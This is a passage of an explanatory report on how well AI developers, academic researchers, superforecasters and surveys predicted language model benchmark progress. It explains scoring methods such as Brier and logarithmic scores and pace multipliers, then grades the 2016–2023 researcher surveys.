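# How well AI developers and outside forecasters predicted language model progress

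## Who forecasts AI progress, and what they forecast

In July 2025 an AI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for pre-university mathematicians. In 2022, superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts) had given that outcome a 2.3% probability, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

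A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to write text of its own, including computer code and mathematical proofs. Since 2016, heads of AI companies, university researchers, professional forecasters and members of the public have recorded predictions about what these models would be able to do, and by when. Many of the predicted dates have now passed, so it is possible to check who was right, and in particular whether the people building the models predicted their progress any better than outsiders did.

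### Forecasts, resolution and calibration

In this report, a forecast is a statement about the future that events can prove right or wrong. It may be a probability, a date or a number, such as the best score on a test at the end of next year. Careful forecasters add a range and say how likely it is to contain the true value.

Resolution means settling the question by comparing the forecast with what happened, under rules fixed in advance. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six Olympiad problems and earned 35 of 42 points, as graded by the competition's own coordinators. OpenAI had announced the same standard two days earlier, but its graders were former contestants, according to SiliconANGLE's *New Google AI system wins gold medal in prestigious math competition*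 (2025). The date on which a question about "gold-medal performance" resolves therefore depends on whether the question requires official grading. The difference here is only two days, but the choice of grader can also change the score. On the mathematics test FrontierMath, OpenAI's internal evaluation gave its o3 model about 25%, while the best figure that the research group Epoch AI obtained for o3 was closer to 18.7%.

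Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Judging calibration takes a batch of forecasts, because even events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. In a survey that the outlet AI Digest ran on AI progress in 2025, participants could attach 80% ranges to their answers. Epoch AI's review of the survey found that 87% of the ranges for a coding test contained the true score, which suggests they were somewhat too wide. For a cybersecurity test, 70% did, which suggests those ranges were somewhat too narrow. This is only rough evidence of calibration, because participants were all answering the same question for each test, so one surprise could make many of them wrong at once.

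### The tests that recur

Many of these forecasts concern benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, usually the percentage solved, which gives forecasters a number to predict. But benchmarks can saturate, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that they no longer separate models. This can happen quickly. Top models passed human level on GLUE, a language test, within a year of its release in 2018, as Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) noted in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*.

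Their own replacement, MMLU, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Random guessing scores 25%. About six months later, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) released MATH in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, each with a final answer that a program can check. They forecast that, if the trend they saw continued, a model would need around 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to score 40%. The largest model they tested had 175 billion (1.75 × 10^11), so they looked to new algorithms instead. The third of the older tests, QuALITY, measures reading comprehension. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wrote questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They classed a question as hard if most people got it wrong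 after 45 seconds with the passage.

Newer benchmarks mostly test agents, which are models that can run commands and use tools over many steps.

- SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real faults in Python software. The model must repair the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. The faults come from a set of 2,294 in *SWE-bench* (2023); 93 developers screened them, as described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).
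- Cybench, which Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cybench*, has 40 tasks from professional-level security contests, where competitors exploit a flaw to find a hidden string. The first human team to solve each one needed anything from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.
- OSWorld has 369 everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, on a real desktop. It comes from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*.
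- RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code and 1 matches human experts, so a model can score above 1.
- FrontierMath is a set of original research-level problems with checkable answers. A typical one takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.
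- LiveCodeBench Pro had 584 contest programming problems when Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) presented it in *LiveCodeBench Pro*. They add problems as contests take place, so that models are less likely to have met the answers in training.

The table shows the models' starting scores. Those for Cybench, RE-Bench and FrontierMath are the ones Epoch AI gives for the 2025 survey, and the others come from the publications that introduced the tests.

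| Test | Early model score | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.9% (2020) | About 90%, an estimate for experts |
| MATH | 6.9% (2021) | 40% to 90% among six university students |
| QuALITY | 55.4% (2021) | 93.5% |
| OSWorld | 12.2% (2024) | 72.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% (2024) | No measurement |
| Cybench | 35% (end of 2024) | At least one team solved every task |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 (end of 2024) | 1, by definition |
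| FrontierMath | 2% (end of 2024) | Hours to days of work per problem |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard tier | 0% (2025) | Beyond more than 99.9% of contestants |

Some of these tests have a ceiling below 100%. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had stopped reporting scores on the test after the best result rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Its engineers had audited 138 problems that o3 often failed and found 59.4% of them defective, which is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole test. Every frontier model they examined could also reproduce some of the problems or solutions from memory, which inflates scores. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

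Benchmarks also change while forecasts about them are open. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, leaving 295 problems in the base set (Tiers 1–3) and 43 in the hardest group, Tier 4. Epoch AI had said that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades. A month before the correction, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) described a system that solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems.

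METR's time horizon works differently, since it turns success rates into a length of time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people between one second and 30 hours. They ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve for its chance of success:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

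Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's time horizon, h, is the length of task it completes half the time, because when t equals h the bracket is zero and p is 50%. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. In the fitted trend, the horizon doubled every 207 days. By late 2026 METR's suite had grown to 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

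People often misread this measure. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that a two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, not to how long an agent can run unattended. It also doesn't mean that the agent does such work reliably. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter. METR's fitting rule also leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours, which limits the measure in practice.

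### Three meanings of "capability jump"

Forecasters who argue about whether AI "jumped" are often talking about different things.

A *fast gain* is a large rise in a benchmark score between two dates. For example, the best score on FrontierMath went from 2% to about 25% within a month of the benchmark's release, when OpenAI announced o3.

A *trend break* is a result far from the line that earlier results followed. Kwa and colleagues found that o3's time horizon was further above the long-run trend than chance would readily explain (p = 0.006).

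A *sudden ability* appears in comparisons of models by size, not by date. On MMLU, the three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about 25%, no better than guessing, and the largest scored 43.9%.

An invented benchmark makes the difference easier to see. Suppose the best score develops like this:

| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Log-odds | −3.9 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

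The score rises quickly between months 6 and 12, by 38 points, but this is not a break in the trend. The bottom row gives the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). Steady progress often looks straighter on this scale than in percentages, and here every step is about the same size. Someone who extended the log-odds line from the first two scores would have predicted 48% for month 12, compared with 22% for someone who extended the percentages.

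If the scores had instead been 10, 11, 12, 13 and 19%, the last gain would have been modest, at six points in six months. In log-odds, though, it would have been more than four times as large as any earlier step, so the trend would have broken without a fast gain. Neither series can show a sudden ability, because that requires comparing models of several sizes. If the developer of the 50% model had also trained three smaller versions that scored 44, 46 and 48%, size would explain little of the rise from 12% to 50%, but a better training method might explain it.

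### From insiders to outsiders

An insider works at a company that trains frontier models, the most capable of their time, and can see results before publication. Everyone else is an outsider, though some outsiders stand much closer than others. Roughly in order:

1. Company leaders, who can see results from across the firm and have a commercial stake in what they say publicly.
2. Company research staff, who run the experiments.
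3. Former staff, whose inside knowledge stops on the day they leave.
4. Academic AI researchers.
5. Specialist forecasters, who study AI progress closely, at groups such as Epoch AI or on their own.
6. Superforecasters, whose record of accuracy is, in the words of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks*, "over short time horizons", and mostly on political and economic questions.
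7. Crowds, meaning whoever answers an open survey or enters a number on a forecasting site.
8. The general public.

Placing academic AI researchers fourth needs defending, because surveys usually label them "experts". They are experts in the subject, but that doesn't give them early access to new models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares "domain experts" with superforecasters among the 169 participants in the 2022 tournament that produced the Olympiad forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 through the interface that OpenAI offered to outside users. They gave the smaller GPT-2 models extra training in mathematics but could not do the same for GPT-3, because the interface imposed a restriction that OpenAI's own staff did not face.

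The order reflects access to unpublished results, then closeness to the field, not skill. A specialist who follows every new model may well know more about recent progress than a professor who works on something else. People also move between groups, as one co-author of METR's time-horizon paper did by joining the AI company Anthropic before the paper appeared. The AI Digest survey fits two groups, because its 421 participants came mainly through social media and a newsletter, like a crowd, but 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI.

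Insiders can have privileged access to a benchmark too. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of its problems.

### Why safety planning depends on forecasts

Kwa and colleagues point out that many frontier developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to what their models can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, includes forecasting capabilities as well as measuring them. Measurement alone comes too late if a safeguard takes long to build. With time horizons doubling every 207 days, a safeguard that takes eighteen months to build will be ready when the models in use have horizons about six times as long as when work began. Its builders therefore have to design for models that nobody has tested yet, and somebody has to estimate when a dangerous ability will arrive. An estimate that is a year too late will probably make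 the safeguard a year late as well.

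## How to score a forecast of AI progress

Scoring a forecast takes six steps: find the dated wording, set the resolution rule, note what people knew on that date, choose a scoring method, compare the result with a simple baseline, and pool it with other questions. It is best to settle the wording and the resolution rule before looking up the outcome, because someone who knows what happened can easily read a vague prediction too generously or too harshly.

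### The wording, the rule and the date

A forecaster writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions for 2025 on 13 December 2024. A year later, the predictions turned out to be somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI companies' revenue. The forecaster suspected they had made the opposite mistake in earlier years, but had no clear predictions on record from then to check this against.

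The record should also show whose forecast it is. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* attributes the prediction to Anthropic and two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, but not necessarily to most of the company's employees. Anthropic often describes the predicted system as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and nobody can score that phrase until someone specifies what the system would have to do.

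Scoring a forecast requires checking the question as well as the answer, because the answer can depend on how the question is framed. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examined a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of such machines, and their median answer was 20. Others were asked for the probability of such machines within 20 years, and their median answer was 30%.

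The next step is to set the resolution rule. For the 2025 survey, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland accepted only first attempts on SWE-bench Verified (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025), so they didn't count the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3, which they understood to be a best-of-five result. They tied the Cybench question to the 40 tasks in the August 2024 publication, in case the benchmark changed.

Even a careful rule for resolving a question can fail if a developer changes the framework it depends on. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would rate a model as "High" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats by the end of 2025. OpenAI replaced its risk framework in April, and Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve the question as ambiguous. Epoch AI's later review lists it as a yes. The median forecast was 30%, which would score poorly if the question resolved as yes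 and would not be scored if it was ambiguous. Ideally, whoever makes such choices has no forecast of their own at stake. Eli Lifland, who resolved the 2025 questions and chose the scoring method, kept his name off the leaderboard for that reason, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

The date of a forecast shows what the forecaster could have known. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 partway through. o3's reported score of 24% on FrontierMath was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards had an easier question, so the two groups need separate scores. An insider who has seen an unpublished result and an outsider who answers on the same day without it also need separate scores.

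### Scoring a probability

For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability that the forecaster gave the event, and let o be 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is

(p − o)²

It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is

−ln p

where p now stands for the probability given to whatever actually happened. It is 0 for someone who was certain and right, and it has no upper limit.

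Both scores are proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if forecasters get their best expected result by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score this is easy to check. Someone who believes the probability is q but states p expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The slope of this expression is 2(p − q), so its lowest point is at p = q. A person who thinks an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%. With the plain error, |p − o|, the same person would expect 0.42 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%, so exaggerating would improve their expected score.

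The forecasts of an Olympiad gold medal from the 2022 tournament come out as follows.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Brier score | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Logarithmic score | 3.8 | 2.5 |

Both groups scored badly, though the experts did better. Dividing the experts' 8.6% by the superforecasters' 2.3% gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.7, which measures how strongly the event favours the experts' forecast over the superforecasters'. A reader who began with even odds on which group had the better view of this question should move to 3.7 to 1 in favour of the experts, or a probability of about 79%. The difference between the two groups' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of this ratio.

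The Olympiad result is some evidence about which group understood AI better, but it can't establish who is calibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3% to each of 43 unrelated events has a 63% chance of seeing at least one of them happen, and people will probably remember that one. Suppose the superforecasters had also given 2.3%, and the other group 8.6%, to other unrelated events that then did not happen. Each of those events would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of 0.977 to 0.914, or 1.07, so about 20 of them would cancel the evidence from the Olympiad result.

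Very low probabilities are even harder to tell apart. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* gives the example of AI causing human extinction by 2100, which superforecasters gave a 0.4% chance and domain experts 3%. If humanity survives, the likelihood ratio will be only 1.03 in favour of the superforecasters.

The choice between the two scores matters most for forecasters who were confidently wrong. If the superforecasters had given the Olympiad result 0.1% instead of 2.3%, their Brier score would have risen from 0.95 to just under 1.00, but their logarithmic score would have risen from 3.8 to 6.9. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes the Brier score as penalizing outlying predictions less. Adamczewski found that squared error had distorted earlier analyses of the researcher survey for the same reason. Those analyses used it to fit curves to people's answers.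 One respondent had given 90% for a certain year, but the fitted curve gave more than 99.9%. The odds differ by a factor of 777, but the squared error is small.

The logarithmic score is therefore more useful for rare and dangerous events, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% should change what people do. But a single forecast of 0% for something that happens makes the average score infinite. The forecasting site Metaculus bases its ranking of AI forecasters on logarithmic scores, according to its *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*.

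### Scoring a number

Most benchmark forecasts are numerical. If the forecaster gave a probability distribution, the simplest check is the percentile rank, which is the share of the distribution below the outcome. A rank of 95 means the forecaster saw only a 5% chance of a higher result. Over many unrelated questions, a calibrated forecaster's ranks spread evenly from 0 to 100. Ranks bunched near 100 on benchmark questions mean the forecaster keeps underestimating progress. If the ranks bunch at both ends, the forecaster's distributions are too narrow.

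Percentile ranks give no credit for precision, though. A quantile score does, and *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) writes it as

QS = (1{y ≤ x} − τ)(x − y)

Here x is the value the forecaster gave for quantile τ, such as the 90th percentile (τ = 0.9), and y is the outcome. The term 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at or below x, and 0 otherwise. For a 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 for each point the outcome is above x and 0.1 for each point it is below.

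Two hypothetical forecasters both give a median of 62%. One gives a narrow 80% range, from 50% to 75%, and the other gives a wide one, from 35% to 90%. The table shows the sum of each forecaster's quantile scores at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, where lower is better.

| Outcome | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 82% | 19.5 | 15.5 |

The narrow range scores better than the wide one when the outcome is close to the median, but worse when it is far from it. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the idea to a full distribution. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that it adds together the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as whether the result will be at most 50% or at most 51%. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists CRPS as strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected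 score only by reporting the distribution they actually believe.

Many AI forecasts are a single number, and the right way to score one depends on whether that number is a median or a mean. *Forecaster's Dilemma* matches absolute error with medians and squared error with means. The headline forecast of the 2025 survey was the median of the respondents' medians, so absolute error is the right choice for scoring it.

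### Log-odds and the pace multiplier

An error of seven percentage points matters more at 90% than at 50%. Log-odds allow a fairer comparison, as in these two rows of the 2025 survey (log-odds in brackets).

| | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected gain | Actual gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% (−0.62) | 62% (0.49) | 82% (1.52) | 1.11 | 2.14 | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% (0.93) | 88% (1.99) | 80.9% (1.44) | 1.06 | 0.51 | 0.5 |

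Scores on Cybench rose about 1.9 times as much as the median forecaster expected, while scores on SWE-bench Verified rose about half as much as expected. Forecasters had expected nearly the same gain on both tests, though this isn't apparent in percentage points, where the expected rise was 27 on Cybench and 16 on SWE-bench Verified.

The calculation assumes that a model could reach 100%. If faulty problems limit the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified to 90%, the calculation should use ln(p/(0.9 − p)), and the ratio drops from a half to about a third. The maximum can also be above 1. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used 1.67 for RE-Bench.

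The ratios in the table are examples of a pace multiplier:

pace = (actual progress ÷ time taken) ÷ (predicted progress ÷ time allowed)

When a forecast and its outcome cover the same year, the multiplier is actual progress divided by predicted progress. A multiplier of 1 means that progress was on pace, and 0.5 means it was half as fast as predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses this measure for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the group published in 2025. The measure is useful because it can be used to revise predicted dates. At a steady pace of 0.65, progress predicted for the next 12 months takes about 18 months.

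For quantities that grow by multiplying, such as revenue or time horizons, progress should be counted in doublings. If a forecaster predicted a fourfold rise and the quantity only doubled, one of the two predicted doublings happened, so the pace was 0.5 times the forecast. Comparing the raw increases would give a third.

### Simple baselines

A score shows whether a forecaster added anything only when it is compared with the score of a method that requires no judgement. The simplest such method forecasts no change from the starting value. Another, trend extrapolation, assumes the recent trend will continue.

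Forecasts that simply assume no change or extend the past trend are harder to beat than they look. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament beat neither baseline, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores change quickly, which makes no change a weak baseline, so comparing a forecast with the trend is a more serious test.

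Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores in two stages. They first fitted a straight line relating release date to leading models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped logistic curve relating rating to benchmark score, which is a straight line when the score is expressed in log-odds. On past data from six other benchmarks, the method's typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. Some of those trials were of forecasts only two months ahead.

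Their forecasts for January 2026 make a useful baseline for the survey.

| Error in percentage points | Cybench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 47 | 9.2 |
| Trend | 16 | 6.1 |
| Survey median | 20 | 7.1 |

The trend did slightly better than the survey on both tests, but it was published in February 2025, after the survey had closed. On RE-Bench it did far worse. The trend's forecast was 0.73 and the survey median was 1.1, while the actual score was 1.13. A trend forecast also depends on which data it uses. Pimpale and colleagues forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified using only results from their own simple agent, and 87% when they included the best public results.

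A skill score is 1 minus the forecaster's error divided by the baseline's error. Against a baseline that assumes no change, the survey median has a skill score of 0.57 on Cybench and 0.23 on SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters improved more on the baseline for Cybench, even though their error there was larger.

### Pooling questions

The usual way to rank forecasters is by their average score over many questions, as *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) recommends. With AI questions, "many" is hard to achieve. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying ability. If the errors on n questions have a correlation of r with one another, together they carry about as much information as

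n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, five benchmarks are worth about 1.7. A forecaster who gets all five right may have been right about one thing.

The overall score also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Of the 15 numerical predictions that the AI Futures Project graded, seven were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally, the average pace was 75% and the median 84%. Averaging within categories first gave between 58% and 66%. The group preferred the category figures because it thinks computing power is less central to the pace of AI progress than seven predictions out of 15 would suggest. That is a reasonable argument, but the choice changes the overall score by up to 26 percentage points, so it is better to make it before seeing the results.

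The geometric mean is the right average for pace multipliers, because going twice as fast as forecast on one test and half as fast on another should cancel out. The multipliers for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, 1.9 and 0.5, have an ordinary mean of 1.2, which would suggest that progress on the two together was 20% faster than forecast. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.0.

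The same problem arises when pooling forecasts from different people. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasters, one giving 1% and 10%, the other 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary means are almost the same, at 5.5% and 5.05%, but taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2% and 1.0%. The geometric mean gives extreme forecasts more influence, which improves the pooled forecast if they are well founded and worsens it if they are careless.

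### Common traps

Using the wrong starting value distorts the measured pace of progress. The organisers of the 2025 survey told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%. Binksmith and colleagues later explained that the organisers did not know the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If forecasters had expected the same gain in log-odds from 45%, they would have predicted 71%, and the pace multiplier would have been 1.5 instead of 1.9. For SWE-bench Verified, the calculation above starts from o3's score of 71.7%, which the survey's rule excluded. If we start instead from 62%, the best eligible score in December 2024, progress was about 0.6 times as fast as forecast.

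The survey's revenue question used a combined figure of $4.7 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the combined figure at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion, so the outdated figure explains only part of the forecast error.

Starting values can also change after the forecast. *AI 2027* included estimates of how much AI was speeding up AI research, and its forecasters later lowered their estimate for early 2025. Suppose they had started from a speed-up of 1.3 and predicted 1.6, then decided that the true figures were 1.1 at the start and 1.3 at the end. Measured from the old starting value, there was no progress, but measured from the new one, the speed-up grew by 0.2 instead of the predicted 0.3, a pace of 0.67. One of the forecasters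 explained on the blog Second Thoughts that a low figure of 17% came mostly from such a revision, and much less from slow growth.

**Changed benchmark versions.** OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about 10% of the tasks rely on live web data, so scores from the start and end of that year don't measure exactly the same thing. The survey asked about all seven RE-Bench tasks, but the result used to score the forecasts covers five. When METR updated its time-horizon tasks, the AI Futures Project adjusted its earlier prediction before comparing it with the new measurements. Such an adjustment is the right approach when enough models have been tested on both versions.

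A question about the "best score" usually resolves on the best published score, which may be lower than the best score models could achieve. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro, but Epoch AI thought it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have done better if tested. Some survey respondents lowered their Cybench forecasts because they expected companies to withhold high hacking scores. They were predicting disclosure as well as ability, so one number can't show which of the two they got wrong.

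**Predictions selected after the fact.** *Forecaster's Dilemma* explains how judging forecasters only on extreme events that occurred favors those who always predict extremes. Someone who gave 90% to every proposed AI breakthrough would beat both tournament groups on the Olympiad question. Grading every prediction avoids this bias. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the following year, lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025. Its success rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. This measures how often the predictions came true, but judging calibration requires a probability for each one.

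Graders can also drop predictions from the list they score. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a higher estimate than in the earlier grading. But it leaves out the scenario's mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where actual scores had been well behind the prediction. Part of the apparent acceleration may come from that omission.

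**Goals and scenarios may not be forecasts.** A company that aims to build something by a certain date hasn't said how likely it is to succeed. Its goal counts as a forecast only if the company also says what it expects to happen. Similarly, *AI 2027* has AI reaching superhuman coding in March 2027, but Lifland, one of its authors, gave 2030 as his own median forecast. Superhuman coding could arrive years after the scenario's date without his forecast being wrong.

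## Scoring the surveys and tournaments of 2016 to 2023

Between 2016 and 2023, AI researchers answered three large surveys about the future of their field, and forecasters competed for prize money in three contests. Most of their forecasts about language benchmarks were too low, while those about other measures, such as computing power, were more often too high.

### The 2016 survey of researchers

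For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. Most respondents (82%) worked in academia, so they were mainly outsiders on the scale used here.

The researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. Each person was asked about only some of the milestones, so each milestone received between 24 and 52 answers. In the combined forecast, 20 of the 32 had at least an even chance of being reached within ten years.

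In *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2023, Scott Alexander compared the median date for each milestone on the list with his best estimate of the year AI reached it. He found six dates that were too early and six that were too late, and called the overall result "just right". Of the milestones that respondents had been 90% sure AI would reach by then, it had missed only one, which was beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds.

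This verdict depends on the choice of median. Alexander took the year in which respondents thought the chance would reach 50%. Grace and colleagues also asked other respondents for the probability by a given year, and combined the two sets of answers. The table shows both medians for some milestones, along with the dates researchers gave when Grace repeated the survey in 2022.

| Milestone | 2016 date, Alexander | 2016 date, Grace and colleagues | 2022 date | Reached, as judged in 2023 |
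|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2020 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2024 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Look up facts better than an expert | 2021 | 2023 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in a game | 2026 | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
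| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2019 | 2024 | Not yet |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2021–22 | 2022 | 2027 | Not yet |

The history essay is Alexander's best example of an accurate forecast, but its combined date was three years too late. At least eight of the 32 milestones arrived a year or more before their combined dates, and four were overdue in 2023. The researchers surveyed in 2016 therefore probably expected slightly slower progress than occurred, but their forecasts were much closer than those of the researchers surveyed in 2022.

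Their dates for mathematics look much worse. The median date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a North American undergraduate contest, was 2051 by Alexander's measure and 2050 by the combined one. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The contests differ, but that result makes a Putnam forecast of 2050 hard to defend. By 2022 researchers had already changed their Putnam date to 2027.

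### The 2022 survey

In the summer of 2022, Grace asked researchers from the same two conferences the same questions. Only about 6% of respondents had also answered in 2016. By the time Alexander graded their forecasts, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the median forecast date. It reached eight of them before the year by which respondents had given even a 10% chance of success.

Three of the nine had already happened when the survey went out. Grace kept them so that the two surveys would match. Researchers expected that AI would not be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although a program called Pluribus had already beaten top professionals in 2019. Some respondents may have assumed that a question about the future must be about something harder than AI could already do.

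That explanation doesn't work for five other milestones. The researchers had expected each to take between four and ten years, but the judges decided that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey ended, had met all five.

Nine misses out of nine is still weaker evidence than it looks. Only six were real forecasts, and a single product settled five of them, so the errors were closely related. The order in which the researchers expected the milestones to be reached is a better indication of how little they could foresee. Its correlation with the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, and they expected the Angry Birds milestone first, as in 2016.

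Alexander also compared the dates in the two surveys. If nothing surprising happens, a well-informed group should give the same date in 2022 as in 2016, while a group that always answers "six years from now" will give a date six years later. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two. A habit of giving similar waiting times could have made the same group look accurate in 2016 and badly wrong in 2022, when progress was faster.

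### The 2023 survey and the date for "every task"

In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues expanded the survey to six publication venues and 2,778 respondents (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The task list grew to 39, with about 250 estimates for each task. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could make AI do it within a year, if it chose to.

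For the 32 tasks that also appeared in 2022, the expected date moved one year earlier on average. Because a year had passed, the expected wait became about two years shorter. The date moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11.

The best-known result is the forecast year when machines will have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This forecast moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The table also shows a second question, about when machines will be able to do every occupation. The number of respondents for 2022 comes from the journal version of the 2023 study, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues.

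| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Nobody can score these dates yet. The first test will come in 2027, the year by which the 2023 respondents gave AI a 10% chance of being able to do every task. It will be a weak test, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

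### How wording and curve fitting shift the dates

In 2023, respondents' date for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than their date for every task, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several possible reasons. Before answering about all occupations, respondents considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Also, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

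Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found only one that gave the later date, for occupations. That article also gave the date for tasks. Six others gave only the date for tasks, and the remaining 13 gave neither.

The dates also depended on whether the survey asked for years or probabilities. In 2023, respondents who named years gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities put the same chance at 34 years. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight in the published date of 2047.

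Calculating that date takes two more steps:

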